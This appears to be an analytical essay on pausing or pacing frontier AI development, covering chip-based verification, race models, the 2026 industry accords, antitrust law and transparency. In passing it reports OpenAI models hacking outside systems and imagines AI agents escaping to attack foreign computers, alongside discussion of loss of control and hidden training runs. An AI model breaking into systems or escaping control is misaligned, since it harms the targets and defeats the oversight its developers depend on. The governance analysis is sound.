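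The supply of chips gives them some reason for confidence. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A country shut out of this supply chain could not quickly build its own. China is the main exception, since it already makes some notable AI chips. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country by late 2025.

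Secret projects are harder to rule out. The team thinks data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. But 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, so a determined government could probably break the rule without getting caught.

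It would still be a long way from superintelligence. A run a thousand times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would take the same cluster about 32 years, and even 10,000 chips would need more than three. At first, then, projects small enough to hide would be too slow to be very dangerous. That would change as efficiency improved, so the answer to Raymond's fear of secret projects also depends on restricting research. If the restrictions failed, Raymond would probably be right that government agencies used to secrecy would be ahead, because they are best placed to hide a data center.

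### Surveillance and free inquiry

OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, but they did not distinguish between monitoring chips and monitoring people. Aguirre argues that limits on hardware need very little surveillance. Only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and the chips could report how much computing they had done without revealing anyone's data. He admits in a note that this much government control over computing would look a lot like nationalization. Ordinary people would hardly notice, though, because very few individuals own close to 16 H100 chips.

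The restrictions on research are much more intrusive. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Monitoring the 5,000 or so researchers at the top AI companies would be manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a different approach would be hard to detect. A serious attempt to find them could require much of the surveillance that OpenAI's leaders feared.

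Secrecy about research has legal precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. Whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech is unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, The Progressive, before the Supreme Court could decide. The draft's restrictions would affect ordinary life more, since methods that could lead to superintelligence also improve commercial software.

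Goertzel bases his objection of principle on Max More's proposal that people should be free to innovate unless a restriction is proportionate to the danger and its own drawbacks have been considered. Goertzel compares this to free speech. A government may punish someone for shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, but it doesn't ban all speech that might lead somebody to do harm. In 2023 he thought the danger from AI fell far short of that standard, partly because he expected language models to remain incapable of long, original reasoning. They have since become capable of it, so his conclusion needs a new argument. The principle allows restrictions when the danger is clear. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is enough to justify restrictions, but someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could accept the same principle and reject their treaty.

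They also answer the charge that their plan would encourage authoritarian government. They say that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This is a reasonable point, but it assumes that somebody could control superintelligence, and their main reason for wanting a halt is that probably nobody could.

### Models to study, stored-up chips and lost benefits

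Amodei's main objection to the pause proposed in 2023 was that safety researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

That is a good reason for having waited, but it makes the objection much weaker now. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, so researchers would still have all that material to study. But they could retrain those models only up to the limit, and could use only approved methods in monitored runs. A new safety technique that also made models more capable might be illegal.

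Researchers also can't learn everything from today's models. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, and conclude that nobody should build such systems yet. Bostrom starts from a similar premise but would move quickly until a dangerous system exists, then pause to study it. Who is right depends mainly on whether people could keep such a system contained while they worked on it. Some developers hope that AI will do most of the safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that people might be unable to trust the more capable ones that could.

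The objection about stockpiled chips applies to any pause in which factories keep producing them. If the available computing power doubled every six months, as in one of Li Gan's scenarios, developers would have four times as much after a year. They could then go straight to a much larger model, skipping intermediate ones that people might have learned from. But without the pause, they would have had the same chips by that date, and probably better methods. The jump could cancel much of the delay, but it shouldn't make AGI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. The draft deals with this by letting the two leading countries limit yearly chip production and by forbidding work on better chips.

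The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. Like Bostrom, Goertzel points to the people who will die of aging while they wait for AGI, and he quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach as saying that people will certainly die if we don't build it. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre replies that most of what people want from AI doesn't require AGI, which he defines as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks systems that lack at least one of these are much easier to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matches human experts but lacks generality because it does only one kind of task.

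Nobody knows how much medical progress such tools could deliver on their own. If they could deliver most of it, a halt would sacrifice relatively little, but if curing aging requires a general system that can run a research program by itself, the loss could be enormous. Either way, a halt now would sacrifice less than one in 2023 would have. Goertzel complained that stopping at GPT-4 would leave the world with "banal and hallucinatory" chatbots, but the models people would keep today are far better.

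### Other plans for stopping or slowing

Aguirre, who helped found the institute that published the 2023 letter, would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI team's limit. He would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s, so that no system works too fast for people to follow. He would also require chips in large clusters to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep working.

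These limits are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that they would probably not prevent AGI, so he relies on liability and licensing to do that. A company that built a system combining autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm the system did, even if the company had been careful, and its executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. He hopes companies would then choose to build safer tools.

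Aguirre's plan doesn't forbid research, which makes it easier to accept but also makes its limits weaken faster. He acknowledges this and would let an international agency lower the limits. If training efficiency tripled every year, the agency would have to lower the training limit to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP within four years to keep it equally strict. That is close to the level at which Aguirre would currently require developers only to register a training run.

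The AI Futures Project offers something between a treaty and a unilateral stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause immediately and then negotiate with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary, and that the pause would show China that the United States was serious. Lifland would accept either Plan A, the project's own proposal for an international slowdown, or Plan S, the MIRI draft. If the talks failed, Plan B would combine a slow resumption of American work with attempts to slow China down. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that, although Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, starting at home may be better in practice.

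The weak point of this plan is that it leaves little time for negotiation. If the American lead is about six months, a much longer pause would lose that lead. The START I treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since a pause would leave them less to copy. Even so, negotiators would probably need to have most of the treaty written, and ways of checking compliance tested, before the pause began.

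In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems they would need to halt AI if they ever chose to. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Barnett and Scher want a halt, which they rate as less likely to end in loss of control than a government-run race, light regulation or mutual threats of sabotage. They admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. But people who disagree with their case for a halt could still want the switch, so that governments could stop AI if they later needed to.

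Building an off switch is also an answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. Safety researchers may have had little to study, but governments could have started tracking chips and testing inspections while there were far fewer chips to find.

### What slowing has achieved so far

No leading developer paused in response to the 2023 letter. As Goertzel pointed out, Elon Musk supported it while pushing for his own generative AI at Twitter. Musk has since indicated that he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. The letter called on governments to step in if the companies didn't stop, and no government did. Its failure therefore confirms what few would have doubted, that companies won't stop just because a large number of people ask them to.

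Companies have been more willing to slow down in 2026. In June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modeled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "full speed ahead".

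The break-in at Hugging Face then forced OpenAI to pause its own training, as Sam Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and employees of several companies signed a public statement in favor of pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the time to add serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

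On November 30 Amodei announced a larger step. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), reproduces the passage. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

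The AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect seems to be small mainly because Anthropic carried on with the rest of its research. The project estimates that Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company followed it throughout the period of fastest progress. This shorter wait would have a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

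The two-to-three-day figure measures only part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. The extra weeks may have been worthwhile if they prevent someone from stealing the model or make it noticeably safer, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

It is also weak evidence of what a coordinated delay would do. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability after 12, 13 and 14 months. If only the first company stops all its work for six months, the second still gets there after 13 months, so the world gains one month. If all three stop for six months, the world gains six. Fudan University summarizes a report that makes this point about laboratories in different countries, and concludes that they would have to suspend work together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. A coordinated halt could also cover the research that Anthropic continued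 during its delay.

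## How rivals could cooperate, and what stops them

Halting AGI development and guiding it both require cooperation, but each company and government would prefer the others to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how this can make developers careless even when none of them wants a disaster.

### A race between two teams

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

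A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a team that skips them can overtake almost any rival.

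Suppose *e* and µ are both 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning with an AI that works. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent, and its chance of winning with a working AI is 0.9 × 0.595, or about 54 percent. The team gains from the cut, so the other team has reason to make one too.

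They stop when a further cut would cost as much as it gained. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so

*s* = µ/(*en*)

With these numbers, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's chance of success has fallen from 50 percent to 25 percent. Both teams would be better off if they could commit to complete safety. If µ were 2, neither would gain by cutting safety, and there would be no risk.

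The result changes when each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. Each team then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* at 1, *s* is half of *x*, so weaker teams take more risk. With µ at 2, the better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one third. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency to take more risk when behind.

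When all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the next. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To keep the second team from trying, the leader can be no safer than

*s* = Δ/*e*

again up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster averages 5/12, or about 42 percent. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

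| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster and often reduces it a great deal. More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge.

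### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result is that the teams are safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, which is a problem for an argument that recommends openness.

That safest case has largely disappeared, however, because companies now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores. In 2013 it was reasonable to suppose that AI researchers didn't know their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The practical choice now is whether rivals know mainly their own capability or each other's as well. The table shows that either can be safer, and that public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

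The effect of publishing capabilities also depends on how far ahead the leader turns out to be. When *e* is 1, a leader who is known to be ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution, but one who is ahead by 0.1 takes almost none, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the model gives little reason to expect that publishing their capabilities would lead them to take more precautions.

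The model's biggest simplification is that each team chooses only once, so the prospect of a rival's response can't deter a team from being careless. Later work by Robert Trager and others relaxes some of the model's assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Stafford and colleagues (2022) modeled a race that unfolds over time, in which teams can learn more by waiting. This gives teams a reason to hold back that they don't have in the 2013 model.

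*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The model assumes that the companies care only about profit, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier.

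Suppose both companies are level with safety research. They would earn more by keeping pace with it forever than by racing forever if the yearly risk from racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, is above

(1 − *g*) × (α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which each company's profits grow when both race. If that rate is 30 percent a year and safety research moves at two-thirds of top speed, the threshold is 10 percent a year. Even above the threshold, one company might do better still by racing while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for patterns of behavior that neither company would want to abandon. At low risk they found only racing, at high risk only pacing, and in between both. In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

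In an extension of this model, companies can hide their newest AI systems for a fixed time before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is to keep both of them pacing. Openness has opposite effects in the two models because a team that chooses only once is tempted to take more risks if it knows the race is close, while companies that can keep adjusting need to see each other's progress to respond to cheating.

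*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes companies that, when the risk is high, would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they can monitor each other only imperfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that its rivals will give up first.

Some disclosures may still do harm. A company that warns the public about a dangerous new ability in its model also tells its competitors that the ability is within reach, a concern reflected in the title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). An agreement could reduce this problem if inspectors confirmed that a company was keeping its promises but kept its models' abilities confidential.

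### Whether a state that fears its rival should race

Many American politicians and executives think that the United States has to reach AGI before China, whatever the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a bad strategy even for a selfish state. They grant, among other things, that AGI is feasible soon and could give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

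They argue first that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even if researchers could make AI follow its developers' intentions, people could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and competition could push people to gradually hand over power to machines. AI that finds submarines and missiles could also make nuclear deterrence less stable. Many of the remedies are political and take time. Racing also wastes safety research, because discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody can hold it back. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

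The two philosophers then question whether winning the race would let a state dominate others. A lead of a few months might not be enough, and it might not last. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would reliably stop the most capable states from stealing a model. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the data centers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading state might extend its lead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, and then it wouldn't dominate anyone.

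The paper represents these steps with payoffs to one state. Its numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the added dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

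In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the third row, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. A cautious state would therefore race unless it was completely sure its rival would hold back. The argument succeeds only in the last row, so it depends less on how dangerous racing is than on how much two hostile states could gain by cooperating.

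If the numbers in the last row are taken literally, and *q* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is below two-thirds. That threshold is fairly generous, but holding back still requires some trust in the rival or some way to check what it is doing.

The best objection is that a rival may race whatever anyone else does. Most of the danger would then exist already, and joining the race would add a little to it while greatly reducing the chance of living under the rival's control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic and that a state can influence its rival, because racing persuades the rival that it has to race as well. They also mention that if human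 extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, the outcome when both race could be worse than when the rival races alone. Holding back would then be right even against a rival who was certain to race, provided that a second racer added much to the danger.

They also argued in 2025 that there was no AGI race yet, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers moved freely between companies, and many of the best models were open. This claim is now hard to defend for the companies. It is more plausible for the Chinese government, since research cited in the paper found no good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. If China's developers depend heavily on copying American models, an American race to beat China would also speed up China's progress.

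In its account of two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues instead that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The race model gives this some support, because a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But in the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5. Doubling the lead would make the leader completely safe, but if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, its safety would still be 0.5. Controls on chip exports may well be worthwhile, but their supporters should weigh the benefits against any hostility the controls cause.

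States might also deter each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that each state should be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. Deterrence works only if both sides believe the threat. As companies got better at resisting hackers, states would have to rely on threatening missile strikes, and a government might attack a data center because of a mistaken report. Deterrence also couldn't stop methods and chips from improving, which would eventually let developers do without such large data centers.

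### What the parties have promised

In the second half of 2026, people tried several kinds of cooperation. The value of each depends on what the parties promised, who can check whether they keep their promises, and what they would lose by breaking them.

| Effort | What the parties promised | Who checks | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; they made a request | Nobody | None |
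| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | Reputation |
| US–China hotline, September | A channel for reporting incidents | Each government, through its own intelligence | Loss of trust |
| White House Accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors and a committee of each company's board | Reputation |
| Paris Call, November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Outside testers, in some cases | Reputation |
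| UN Secretary-General's call, November | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None |

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who could have made promises on behalf of their companies if those companies had agreed.

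The request can still help a little, because rivals who would prefer to hold back together but doubt each other need evidence of what the others want. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. But signing requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do when holding back required a large one.

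In September, Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check that it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. The steps could overlap. Anthropic committed only to the first, and has since begun working with evaluators.

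Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of the first step on its own, because Anthropic volunteered and would mainly risk embarrassment if it ignored its evaluators. Even so, evaluators who can say whether a company kept its word would be useful to its rivals, which otherwise have to guess. They would be much more useful if the rivals admitted evaluators too.

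The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves more companies but is less demanding. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed it with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

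None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The reports go to the company's own board, so competitors wouldn't necessarily learn from them whether it was hiding a large lead. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually produce a stronger agreement.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law may make sense one day. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it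 as if the job were done.

On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from auditors might have made those warnings harder to dismiss. But a company that could ignore its own staff without penalty could probably ignore the accord too.

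Of these efforts, only the hotline is a direct arrangement between the American and Chinese governments on AI. In a footnote, Amodei praises the White House for steps to establish an incident-reporting line with China, which it announced when Trump hosted a state visit in September. A hotline can't show that either government is exercising restraint, and each decides what to report. The governments are still likely to use it in some emergencies, because one whose AI agents had escaped and attacked foreign computers would want the other to know that it hadn't ordered the attack. The evidence from the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that two governments need much more than a hotline before they can trust each other to give up something valuable.

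*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the Paris Call, the most international of the declarations. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to accept some outside auditing. Without the two leading governments, the signers had no way to slow the competition that worries them most.

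Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Toda Peace Institute had made a more detailed proposal in reply to Amodei. It argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks that cross borders, and wants the General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next big leap in AI capability. A body with broader legitimacy would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

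Wider membership would make the rules fairer to countries that face the risks without building the technology, but it would probably slow the negotiations. A year is very quick for a treaty, but the companies think they may already be close to automating AI research. The United States and China could start with a narrow agreement and open it to others, as the MIRI draft does.

### The antitrust obstacle

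Antitrust law might stop AI companies from agreeing on a pace of development, even if they trusted each other. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. A joint promise not to release a better model before a certain date could look very much like such an agreement. Violators can face criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

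Good intentions are a poor defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Informal government approval may not help either. In 1940 the Court upheld the price-fixing convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known about their scheme and accepted it. The companies that signed the White House Accord can't assume that it protects an agreement to slow down.

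Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Other forms are legally much safer. A company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November, and can publish its safety methods for others to copy. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, so companies could lawfully seek what the employees' statement asked for. Testing standards are easier to defend than a shared release schedule, but they can also be illegal if companies use them to shut out competitors.

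Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, as it has for farmers' cooperatives and much of the insurance business. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government could therefore remove this obstacle if it wanted to. Until it does, the companies have a good legal reason to avoid the most useful agreements, and they can also use the law as an excuse not to cooperate.

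### Who would gain from a slower race

Antitrust law exists partly because companies often present their own interests as the public's. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading AI companies and their profits. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that it was preparing to go public while telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Amodei might be sincere and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic.

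A limit can protect the leaders, depending on its form. Suppose one company's models score 100 on some measure of capability and another's score 80. If the law lets each improve by 10 percent a year, the second company can't catch up as long as the first uses its full allowance. OpenAI's 2023 proposal to cap yearly growth in capability could have had this effect. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 100 until safety research has advanced, the leader has to wait and the follower can catch up. Something similar happens when the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves, with the leader eventually pausing while the follower keeps racing.

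The fairer rule, however, narrows the gaps between the companies, and in the race model a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without being overtaken. Once several companies had reached the ceiling, each would have more to gain from being the first to exceed it, so inspection and penalties would have to be strongest at that point. A cap that preserved the existing order would probably be easier to enforce because the leader would have less to fear, but this also makes it attractive to the companies already in front.

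The advice to merge raises the same conflict more sharply. Armstrong and colleagues usually find that fewer teams are safer, and a single project would have nobody to race. But it would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes or take its customers, and whoever ran it might control the most powerful technology in the world. A government that allowed the companies to coordinate could limit the permission to safety rules and pacing, publish the terms, bar the companies from discussing prices or customers, and let new companies join on the same conditions. These protections wouldn't remove the leaders' advantage, but they would make it harder for the leaders to increase it in the name of safety.

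## What transparency does, and to whom

Nearly everyone in this debate recommends transparency, but they mean different things by it. Hibbard wanted developers to publish their designs, August wants them to report incidents by a legal deadline, and Amodei wants outside evaluators working in their offices. A company could do any one of these without the others. It could also tell a regulator things it keeps from its rivals. Whether disclosure makes AI safer depends on what the company reveals and who finds out.

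| What the developer reveals | Who learns it | How this can lower the danger | How it can raise the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Governments and the public | They can prepare defenses and decide on rules | Attackers learn what AI could do for them |
| Capabilities | Rivals | They can see whether anyone is breaking an agreement | A close race tempts them to skip precautions |
| Safety practices | Rivals | They can copy what works | They may settle for the weakest practice they see |
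| Safety practices | The public | Outside scientists can find mistakes | Attackers learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Incidents | Regulators and rivals | They can look for the same fault elsewhere | Companies that fear punishment may stop looking for incidents |
| Methods and weights | Evaluators | They can check the company's claims directly | Thieves have another place to steal from |
| Methods | Everyone | More people can find errors | Every developer speeds up |
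| Weights | Everyone | No single group controls the model | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can undo the release |

A company can sometimes get the benefit of transparency without the harm by choosing whom to tell. A regulator that learns of a dangerous ability can prepare for it without alerting attackers. But everyone else then has to trust the regulator's judgment, because they can't see the evidence.

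### Bohr's open world

The classic case for openness between hostile states comes from Niels Bohr, who had doubted in 1939 that physicists could keep fission secret. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), an open letter dated June 9, quotes memoranda he had sent to American and British officials since 1944. He told them that any advantage from the atomic bomb would be temporary, because simpler methods would soon let any large industrial country build one. He argued that protection against secret preparations would require access to all scientific discoveries and international control of "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military", with a standing committee of experts to adjust the controls as the technology changed.

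Bohr thought inspectors would need openness to check an agreement, and he expected it to create the trust that governments needed to reach one. He blamed continued secrecy after the war for increasing suspicion and splitting scientists into separate camps. He wanted the leading countries to make the first offer, since they had the most valuable information to share.

But a government that distrusts its rivals will be reluctant to open its laboratories to them. Bohr knew this. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr thought an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. So Bohr had wanted to approach the Soviets very early, while they were still allies. By 1950 the Soviets had their own bomb, and, as *Bohr sees a second chance* recounts, President Truman had just committed the United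 States to building a far more powerful one.

Decades later, the Soviet Union made something like Bohr's offer. In Abstracts from the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes how Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading adviser on nuclear arms control, opened parts of the Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defense programs to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel argues that this helped to end the arms race. The episode supports Bohr's view that one side can open up first. But the same government was hiding an enormous biological weapons program throughout those years, so its openness about one technology was no guide to its conduct with another.

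Bohr could also advocate sharing scientific knowledge with less risk, because a country with all the published research on fission still needed uranium or plutonium, and inspectors could keep track of both. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, but anyone with a copy of a model's trained weights can skip the most expensive part of the work.

### What openness does to the leader's lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered separately whether developers should be open about their science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected greater openness to have mostly good effects in the short run. Free publication lets more people benefit from existing AI, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Publishing may weaken the incentive to invent things that rivals can copy,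 but it also benefits companies, for instance by attracting researchers.

The long-run effects worried Bostrom more. Suppose the leading developer is twelve months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can take the time and still finish first. If publishing its methods had cut its lead to three months, it would have to choose between safety and winning. But openness also makes it less likely that one small group will end up with all the power, and it lets outsiders contribute to safety research. It also speeds up AI generally, which people alive today have more reason to want than future generations do.

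Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good for both groups. He was more doubtful about openness in science and source code, and possibly in capabilities. This fits the race model, in which public knowledge of capabilities could make the teams safer or more reckless.

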